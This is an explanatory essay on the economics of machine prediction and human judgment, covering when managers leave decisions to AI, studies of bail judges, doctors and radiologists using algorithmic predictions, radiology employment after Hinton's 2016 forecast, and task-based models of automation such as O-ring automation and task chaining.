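The economists present this ordering as speculation. It is weakest in its treatment of the default, which in the model has a payoff of 40 and ends the decision. Where the default only postpones the decision, unpredictable situations still need people. A driverless car that can't interpret a street can stop, but it can't stay there, which is why Waymo has a remote team to help its cars. A factory that shuts down a machine also needs somebody to find out what was wrong and start it again.

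### Leaving a decision to the machine

A person who could improve on every decision a machine makes may still do better to leave some of them to the machine. Agrawal and colleagues show this for one person who oversees many kinds of decision, with a machine making predictions for all of them. The more kinds the person watches, the worse they get at spotting hidden drawbacks in any one.

Suppose the machine always predicts the state correctly, and a manager oversees minor and major decisions, which come up equally often. The payoffs are still 100, −60 and 40, and there is still a 20% chance of a hidden cost. In minor decisions, the hidden cost is 80, and always spotting it is worth 2. In major decisions, it is 160, and always spotting it is worth 10.

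If the manager watches only the major decisions and spots 90% of the hidden costs, the gain is 9. If the manager watches both and spots 70%, the gain is 0.7 × 12, or 8.4. The manager should therefore leave the minor decisions to the machine, because watching them would gain 1.4 but lose 2 on the major ones. An outsider who looked only at the minor decisions would see avoidable mistakes and might conclude that the manager was lazy or trusted the machine too much.

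The economists borrow Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. When a boss is too busy to check what a subordinate proposes, the boss keeps the formal authority but the subordinate has the real authority. Unlike a subordinate, who may want something different from the boss, the machine in this model has no aims of its own. It gains real authority only because the person's attention is scarce.

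Better predictions can move more authority to the machine. Suppose the machine reveals the state only half the time, and the manager spots half of all hidden opportunities however many decisions they watch. Watching both major and minor decisions then gains 8.2, compared with 7.5 for watching only the major ones, so the manager should watch both. The manager watches the minor decisions partly to spot opportunities when there is no prediction, and that reason disappears once the machine always reveals the state. The economists prove that authority shifts this way as long as the person isn't much better at spotting hidden costs than hidden opportunities.

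They also find that the machine gets more authority when high-stakes decisions become more common, though one might expect people to take over as work gets more complex. If major decisions came up twice as often in the example with the perfect machine, watching only those would gain 18, against 15.4 for watching both kinds, so the manager would have more reason than before to concentrate on them. The manager uses judgment more often on the decisions they watch but leaves the others to the machine, so the model does not determine whether they do more judging in total.

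The model assumes that the manager knows in advance which decisions could hide the larger costs, but identifying them is often the hard part. A manager who misjudges this will watch the wrong decisions closely and leave the dangerous ones to the machine.

Programmers who use AI agents face this choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. The economic model would predict this split if planning mistakes do more harm than mistakes in execution. A simpler explanation is that only the user knows what they want, in which case having more attention to spare would not change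 the split much.

Experienced users also seem to choose what to check. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40%, yet they interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5%. If they only trusted the agent more, we would expect them to interrupt it less. Checking fewer steps and stepping in at the important ones is closer to what the manager in the example does, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

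In the Anthropic data, Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. Novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. This pattern resembles the companion model, in which a person needs some skill to benefit from a prediction but gains little from the last increment of skill. The comparison is loose, because knowing a subject isn't the same as judging payoffs, and because Claude may rate users as more expert when their sessions go well. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, which rules out some other explanations but not this effect on the ratings.

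## Do people decide better when a machine predicts for them?

In the economists' models, a prediction never makes anyone worse off, because a person who distrusts it can ignore it. Agrawal and colleagues are more cautious about real people, writing that they can "in some cases" choose better when a machine predicts for them. In studies of judges, doctors and hiring managers, the machines often predicted better than the professionals, but showing people the predictions usually improved their decisions less than the models imply, and sometimes made those decisions worse.

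### How much room there is for improvement

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to build and test an algorithm that makes this prediction. In a simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk New York law told judges to consider.

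The simulation lacks outcomes for jailed defendants. Nobody knows whether they would have come back to court, so nobody can directly check whether an algorithm would have been right to release them. Released defendants with the same record may be a poor guide, because the judge may have jailed the jailed ones for a reason the record leaves out.

This gap can determine the result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges in another city with the city's algorithm under two extreme assumptions. 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every jailed defendant would have behaved well when released, and none did if every one would have got into trouble.

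Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges to get around the problem. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each gets 1,000. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 110 do. The algorithm then selects for jail the 100 of the lenient judge's 900 with the highest predicted risk. If 45 of those 100 missed court, then 90 of the remaining 800 did, 20 fewer than among the strict judge's 800. The lenient judge and the algorithm together jail 200 people, as many as the strict judge, and the comparison uses only defendants whose outcomes are on record.

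The headline figures of 24.7% and 41.9% are less certain than the finding that the algorithm ranks defendants by risk better than judges do. The figures also cover people whom judges jailed but the algorithm would release, and the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done if released.

Emergency doctors make a similar choice when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied nearly 250,000 visits to one large hospital and found that doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. They had no test results for untested patients, so they looked at what happened to those patients afterwards. Many with a high predicted risk later had heart attacks or died. They also compared shifts that happened to test more patients with shifts that tested fewer. High-risk patients were less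 likely to die if they arrived during a shift that tested more, but low-risk patients did no better.

Doctors over-tested low-risk patients and under-tested high-risk ones, which suggests that they misjudged risk. A doctor who fears missing a heart attack will test more people at every level of risk, and one who dislikes needless procedures will test fewer. Neither attitude explains testing a safer patient and sending a riskier one home, because these attitudes change how much risk justifies a test, not which patients the doctor thinks are riskier. The exception is a patient for whom the test is unusually dangerous, since a doctor may have good reason to skip it however high the risk of a heart attack.

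### What radiologists did with a better prediction

Neither of these studies showed anyone a prediction. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 X-rays, estimated the chance of each condition from the image alone. For each patient, the radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and said whether to follow up. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers scored everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

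The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they worked about 4% more slowly. On average, their estimates came no closer to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history reduced their errors by 4%, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

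The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction than without it when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when the AI was uncertain. Someone who interprets a prediction correctly can expect to gain from it or at least lose nothing. The losses also appear in the radiologists' stated probabilities, which don't depend on how much they mind each kind of error. This suggests a mistake in prediction rather than a difference in judgment.

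To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist arrives at a final probability *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *q* is the probability the radiologist would give without the AI, and *L* is how many times likelier the AI's output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Someone who combined the two perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates are 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. If a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition and *L* is 4, the right answer is 50%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist reaches only about 30%.

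Underweighting alone would only make the AI less useful. The harm comes from a second mistake, which is counting some evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI examine the same picture, so the radiologist has already counted some of the AI's evidence. A perfect updater would allow for this overlap when calculating *L*, but the formula fits the data best if we assume that radiologists ignore it.

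Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI gives 30% for the same image. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence raises the estimate, to about 56% under the estimated weights. But the AI's lower figure may mean that the shadow is less alarming than it looked, in which case the estimate should come down. The researchers estimate that radiologists moved in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments because they ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

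The economists' formal models leave out this problem. In them, the machine either reveals the state or gives no information, and the person has no prediction of their own. Radiologists do make their own predictions, and combining one with a machine's prediction based on some of the same evidence takes skill. This skill is separate from judgment in the strict sense, which concerns payoffs. Experience may teach it, but about 60% of the radiologists had already worked with AI tools, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

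Other fields show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but these made up only about a tenth of the comparisons. The better of the two is a demanding benchmark, since a hospital or company often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

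Language models have had mixed results in such tests. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, a random half of them with GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found better results across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The assistant checked their work in the background and interrupted only when it detected a likely mistake. Clinicians may have gained more because they didn't have to weigh a second opinion on every patient. OpenAI took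 part in the study, so it had an interest in the result.

Both studies used models much weaker than those available in late 2026. When the model is stronger, ignoring a good prediction does more harm, and the doctor can improve on the model's predictions in fewer cases.

### When people overrule the machine

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see two risk scores for each defendant, one for missing court and one for being arrested again. Each score runs from 1 to 6, and the two scores determine a recommendation to release or detain. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), between October 2016 and March 2020 the judges overrode the recommendation to release for 12% of low-risk defendants and the recommendation to detain for 54% of high-risk defendants.

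A judge may do this for two different reasons. The judge may accept the score but think that jailing people is worse, or crime less bad, than the system's designers assumed, which is a disagreement about payoffs. Or the judge may think this defendant is safer than the score suggests, which is a disagreement about the prediction.

Angelova and colleagues separated how much risk judges accept from how they rank defendants by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the researchers compare the results with those of releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in how much risk to accept will release the same people, so the same share of them will get into trouble. Any difference in that share must come from how the judge ranks defendants.

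They still had to estimate how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released, and they did this by comparing judges. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see 10% of those released get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 11%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 12%, which is the estimated rate of trouble if the algorithm released the whole group.

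At the same release rates, the people the judges released missed court or were arrested again more often than those the algorithm would have released, by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The roughly 10% who did better than the algorithm were similar to the rest in years of experience, politics and demographics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

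The same study tested whether judges have information the algorithm lacks. The researchers used imitation learning to build a second algorithm that predicts a judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. This copy of the judge lacks whatever the judge picks up outside those facts. The best judges did better than their copies, so the extra information was helping them. The others did worse than their copies, so their extra information, or their use of it, was adding mistakes.

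Some of those mistakes showed up after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The weaker judges then released fewer of their other defendants, and their release rate was down about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The skilled judges didn't react this way. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

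A study of managers who overrule hiring tests found a similar result, in less detail. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at different times in 131 locations. An early version found that workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires. The researchers concluded that these managers made exceptions because they were biased, since exceptions based on better information would have led to better hires.

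That conclusion depends on length of stay being what the firms wanted. A manager who hires a charming applicant with a low score may know that the person will leave in six months and think it worthwhile. Choosing a target for recruiting software raises the same problem, and the remedy is to measure more than one outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues did this for bail and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they looked at, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail. Angelova and colleagues got similar results whether they counted missed court dates, new arrests or only violent offences. So the judges were not sacrificing one of these goals for another. They may have had a goal that nobody recorded, but the law limits bail decisions to the defendant's risk, so such a goal would be a poor justification.

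Judges' own incentives still influence what they do with a recommendation. The Minneapolis Fed notes that a mistaken release becomes visible when the defendant fails to appear, while nobody can observe a mistaken detention. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to be harsh. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for example if judges expect less criticism for a release that the system recommended.

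Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Both results make it harder to separate prediction from judgment, because the same number gave the judge information about the defendant and changed what the judge stood to lose.

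People seem to override predictions for more than one reason. Poor prediction explains why most judges' overrides made outcomes worse at a given release rate. Differences in payoffs help to explain how often judges override and in which direction. Researchers can't separate the two from records of choices alone, as Rust found with Harold Zurcher's bus engines. Agarwal and colleagues could separate them because their radiologists stated a probability as well as a decision. The median radiologist's choices implied that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding, which means following up whenever the chance of a finding is above one in three. A hospital could make the same calculation if it asked its doctors for probabilities in ordinary work, though they would have to make some extra clicks.

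### Which cases should go to the machine?

The radiologists did not combine the AI's predictions well with their own. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, a radiologist did better without it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. If the radiologists had combined the predictions well, the best system would have automated the easy cases and shown a radiologist the AI's prediction in all the others.

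The best division of cases between the AI and radiologists depends on what a missed finding costs. The estimates cover one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), and assume that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should be involved in up to 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The split that minimises errors also saves about $4.90 of reading time per patient compared with having radiologists read every case.

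The saving is probably too optimistic for an ordinary hospital. The calculation covers one condition at a time, and a radiologist who has to check the X-ray for a broken rib anyway saves little time by skipping the lungs. The result also comes from a 2019 image classifier and radiologists who had only a short introduction to it. With training, more cases might be worth sharing between radiologist and AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts which radiologists gain from AI, but those who judge their own accuracy more realistically gain more.

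Another way to split the work is to use the machine's predictions to set how much human attention each case gets. Swedish breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to send most scans to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the programme found 29% more cancers. The manager in the economists' model similarly watches only the major decisions, but in the trial the AI identified which cases needed more attention.

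For bail, the evidence favours choosing which judges may override the algorithm rather than which cases they may override it in, since the judges who beat the algorithm overrode it at similar rates, and for defendants with similar records, as the judges who didn't. A court could let the best 10% of judges override freely and hold the others to the recommendation. It would have to identify the best judges from their results, because experience doesn't predict skill, but a judge with few cases could look skilled by luck. Angelova and colleagues also suggest training, such as teaching judges to consider whether a defendant can afford the bail they set.

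Requiring every judge to follow the recommendation would have a drawback that none of these comparisons measure. Researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved only because judges disagreed about whom to release. If every judge followed the score, the court would no longer see how defendants above the cut-off behave on release, and it couldn't tell when the score had become outdated. To keep checking the score, it would have to keep releasing some defendants whom the algorithm would detain.

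## If prediction is only part of a job, what happens to the job?

The studies of judges and radiologists compared people with machines on one decision. A job contains many decisions and a lot of work that involves no decision. Critics of the prediction-machine view argue that prediction is too small a part of most jobs for its price to determine what happens to them.

The economists accept that prediction is only part of a job, which is one reason they think cheaper prediction could raise or lower employment in any given job. Agrawal and colleagues' most detailed example in 2019 was radiology, which many people expected AI to eliminate early.

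### Two tasks out of 29

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody else on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

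Gans now separates Hinton's forecast that AI would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton's expertise covered the forecast, but the advice also depends on what else radiologists do, who else could do that work, and how many scans patients will need.

Agrawal and colleagues looked up radiologists in O*NET, the database they had used for email. It lists 29 tasks for the job, and image-recognition software directly affects two of them, which are interpreting scans and interpreting images with computer-aided detection. The others include explaining risks to patients, teaching junior doctors, taking biopsies, treating complications and planning treatment.

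Agrawal and colleagues concluded that if software read every scan, people would still have plenty to do, but radiologists might not be the ones to do it. A family doctor or social worker might be better placed to help a patient choose a treatment, and an experienced technologist could supervise the other technologists. *Prediction Machines* had made a similar point in 2018. It listed five roles for people, including choosing which image to take and overriding the machine, and said the future of radiologists depended on whether they were the best people for those roles.

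Reading scans accounts for only two of the 29 tasks on the list, or 7%, which understates its importance. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, which found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. One reader objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, in which case even 36% is too low for them.

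The count also reflects the software of 2019, which could label an image but couldn't write about it. Language models can summarise the patient records in the first task on the list and draft the "comprehensive interpretive reports" in the second. Someone counting today would get more than two, even if the job hadn't changed.

### What happened to radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 in May 2023. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the bureau expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo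 Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016.

Employers want to hire more radiologists. In May 2026 there were 7,469 openings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in 2025 to $571,000, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, but that figure is from a survey by the medical website Medscape that included only about 177 radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports a rise of 6.6%, based on a larger survey of doctors by Doximity.

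Hinton's advice was therefore wrong, and in 2025 he told the *New York Times* that the remark had been only about image analysis. It is less clear that radiologists prospered because reading scans is only part of their job, as the economists argued, since AI hasn't taken over the reading in most hospitals.

Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments had some AI in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. But the college found that AI was not yet reducing radiologists' overall workload. Drafting reports was the most helpful use, but only 11% of departments used AI for it, and only 24% of those said it reduced their workload.

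Mousa's article, first published in September 2025, gives several reasons for this. Most AI products look for a single condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. A product can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate at a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed.

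The law and the payment system also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. The AuntMinnie opinion column *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Katz and disputes his view. If Katz is right, many radiologists keep their jobs because of these rules rather than because of the other 27 tasks.

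Demand has also grown, partly because Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance, and cheaper reading can increase it further. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year, and the hospital laid none off. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. If every type of scan had grown at that rate, the increase would have more than absorbed the 27% gain but not the 98% gain. This history is good evidence that radiologists can keep their jobs when reading gets moderately faster, but weaker evidence that they would keep them if software did nearly all the reading.

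Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. They were clearly at risk and they are doing well, so he thinks we should worry less about other jobs. But that follows only if other workers are in a similar position. No law requires a licensed person to approve the output of software developers or customer service agents, and demand for their work may not grow as quickly as demand for radiology.

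### What an exposure score counts

Researchers use the same kind of task list to score whole economies. An exposure index estimates what share of each occupation's tasks AI could help with, usually by rating the tasks one at a time and adding up the ratings. The best-known example, which Imas discusses in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. It found that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half of their tasks affected.

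A task counts as exposed in that paper if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half. According to the paper, the task may still need a person. Many readers nevertheless think an "80% exposed" job is 80% gone. People made a similar mistake with a dashboard published by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a language model rated how digital each occupation was. They shared it as a forecast of job losses, despite a disclaimer on his site.

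Even when read carefully, an index that adds up task scores assumes that automating one task has no effect on the others. In many jobs it does, because the output is good only if every part is good. In cooking, for example, one bad step can ruin a dish even if the others are done well.

### When the quality of tasks multiplies

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to the tasks within one job. In their model, a job has *n* tasks and a worker has *h* hours to divide among them. Output is the product of the tasks' qualities:

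$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

A task that the worker does has quality *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity. A task that a machine does has a fixed quality θ and takes none of the worker's time. The worker does best to divide the hours equally, so if the machine takes *k* tasks, output is

$$Y = \theta^k \left(\frac{a h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose a consultant analyses data and advises clients. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Half a day on each gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over the analysis at a quality of only 0.4, below the consultant's 0.5, the consultant can spend the whole day advising, at a quality of 1, and output rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

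The consultant now produces 60% more, even though an exposure index would score this job at 50%, which sounds like a threat. Output rises as long as the machine's quality is above 0.25, half the consultant's old quality. In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one task needs only 39% of the worker's old quality to raise output, but a machine that takes over nine needs 77%, because only one task is left to benefit from the extra time.

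Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks at once or none. Suppose a job has three tasks, and a machine can do any of them at a quality of 0.5 for a cost equal to 0.1 units of output per task. The worker alone produces 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.037. Automating one task raises output to 0.125, a gain of 0.088, which is less than the 0.1 cost. Automating two raises it to 0.25, a gain of 0.213 for a cost of 0.2. A company that considered the tasks one at a time would therefore automate none of them. At a machine quality of 0.48, even automating two tasks isn't worthwhile, so a small improvement in quality can move a company from no automation to automating most of the job.

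We can use the same arithmetic to work out how long the worker's advantage lasts. Suppose machines cost so little that the company can ignore their price when it decides whether to keep a person for the third task.

| Machine quality | Output with a person on one task | Output with machines on all three | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.148 |
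| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.010 |

As the machine improves, the person first becomes more valuable, because poor work on the other tasks no longer wastes their good work on the last one. Once the machine's quality passes about two-thirds, the person becomes less valuable, because the machine could do the last task nearly as well. A reader of Imas's article warned white-collar workers that they become more and more valuable until they suddenly aren't. Rising pay in a partly automated job therefore doesn't mean the job is safe.

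The model assumes that workers can turn spare hours into better work. A radiologist with twice as long to talk to a colleague won't give advice that is twice as good, and a hospital may use the spare time to schedule more patients instead. Gans and Goldfarb claim only that exposure indices overstate job losses where tasks are complements. Some of the radiologist's 29 tasks clearly are complements, such as reading a scan and reporting on it, but others, such as taking part in research, could disappear without making a diagnosis worse.

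As with the better drill, higher output per worker can also mean fewer workers. Imas explains that the result depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand. Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company sells 41% more units and needs 29% fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, it sells nearly three times as many units and needs 41% more workers.

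### Steps that AI can run together

In the O-ring model, any task can be automated, regardless of the order in which tasks are done. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that order matters because AI is most useful when it can do several consecutive steps before a person has to check its work.

Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only one of these steps, the data scientist has to write the request and check the result. If AI fetches the data, analyses it and drafts the report in one run, which they call a chain, the data scientist checks only the report. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra check but makes a mistake more likely.

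This can lead a company to give AI a step that a person does faster. Suppose the data scientist takes ten minutes to write and check each request, however many steps it covers, and that AI gets each step right 80% of the time. When the result is wrong, the data scientist starts again. Fetching the data takes eight minutes by hand and an average of 12.5 with AI, so doing it by hand is quicker if AI does no other step. But if AI is already doing the analysis and the report, those two steps take an average of 15.6 minutes. Fetching the data by hand then brings the total to 23.6 minutes, while adding that step to the AI request brings it to only 19.5.

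Chains can also be too long. In an example from the June 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a step costs 1.41 units whether a person does it or AI does it outside a chain. The cost per step falls to 1 in a chain of two and 0.94 in a chain of three, then returns to 1 in a chain of four because longer chains fail more often. More reliable AI makes longer chains worthwhile, and a company may then reorganise the work all at once after years of little change.

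Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas by combining O*NET's task lists, human ratings of exposure, and Anthropic's data on the tasks people use AI for. They found that the steps AI does tend to be next to each other. When two occupations share a similar step, AI is more likely to do it in the occupation where it also does the neighbouring steps. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI does much less of the work where those steps are scattered. These results are evidence against simply adding up exposed tasks. However, they rely on a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. If the model tends to place similar tasks side by side, the steps AI does would look more clustered than they are.

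Chaining may also help explain the British radiologists' experience. A product that looks for one condition gives radiologists one more result to check, and they still have to read the rest of the image and write the report. If software read the whole image and drafted the report, they would need to check its work only once, at the end.

### Who does the remaining tasks?

When AI takes over part of a job, the remaining tasks don't have to stay in the same job. Demirer and colleagues point out that a company may replace several highly skilled workers with one person, possibly less skilled, who oversees the AI and checks its final output.

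*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how companies divide tasks into jobs. A job's pay depends on its most expert task, so an expert who also does simple tasks earns an expert's wage for them. Giving the simple tasks to a lower-paid worker saves money, but that worker has to work out what the expert already knows about the case. Companies divide jobs to balance the wage savings against this extra work.

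As a rough example, an average radiologist working 2,000 hours a year costs about $285 an hour. A radiologic technologist, who operates the scanners, earns a median of about $142,000 a year in the San Francisco Bay Area, or $71 an hour. Ten minutes spent explaining a procedure to a patient costs about $48 if the radiologist does it and $12 if the technologist does. The hospital saves money by giving the task to the technologist unless they need more than about 30 extra minutes to learn about the case. Software that summarises the case well could cut 30 minutes of learning to two. Gans makes the same general point, that AI can change who does which tasks by helping people take over each other's work, without automating any of it.

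In Gans's model, automation splits a job when anyone can connect to the machine in a standard way. It can widen a job when using the machine requires knowledge that only the current worker has. Automation can also protect an expert's job while eliminating the work of the person who used to help. Radiologists often dictate their reports, and hospitals used to send the recordings to people who typed them up. Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2019 that many departments had switched to speech-recognition software, which eliminated transcription work and left the radiologists' jobs intact. An analysis of only the radiologists' tasks would have missed this loss.

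People in lower-paid roles are often learning the trade. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary written with Patrick O'Donnell, argues that AI kept radiology as an occupation but "may be eliminating the way in", because it does the routine work that beginners learned on. The article offers no data for this claim, and its own figures show a shortage of workers. The Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for its size, and employers there made about one hire for every four job postings over the past year. Jones and O'Donnell both run training programmes, so they have an interest in the argument. Still, AI could plausibly remove the entry route in jobs where junior staff mostly prepare work for someone else to approve.

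The tasks a worker keeps also affect pay. The economist David Autor found that 64.5% of the tasks that disappeared from American jobs between 1977 and 2018 were routine, while 75.6% of the new ones were abstract. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the real impact of automation on jobs* reports that pay rose in some occupations that lost routine tasks and fell in others. Autor argues that some workers lost supporting tasks and could spend more time on what they did best, while others lost their main task, "removing what's special about that occupation", and kept only work that many more people could do. London taxi drivers, for example, still drive, but have lost the advantage of knowing the streets.

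### Jobs with one main task

A task count can also make a job look safer than it is. Imas compares a management consultant, whose work includes research, analysis, presentations and client meetings, with a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving. Exposure indices rate the consultant as much more exposed to AI. But AI can do much of the consultant's work without eliminating the job, while a self-driving truck leaves little for the driver to do because other people usually handle the loading and logistics. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living.

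Employers also have more reason to automate a job with few tasks. Suppose that automating one task costs $10 million, and that a company employs 100 people to do the job at $80,000 each. If the task is the whole job, the company saves $8 million a year and recovers its money in 15 months. If the task is one of 20 that take equal time, the company saves at most $400,000 a year and needs at least 25 years. Imas concludes that a job with few tasks can be at risk before AI can do any of them, because companies will work harder to automate them.

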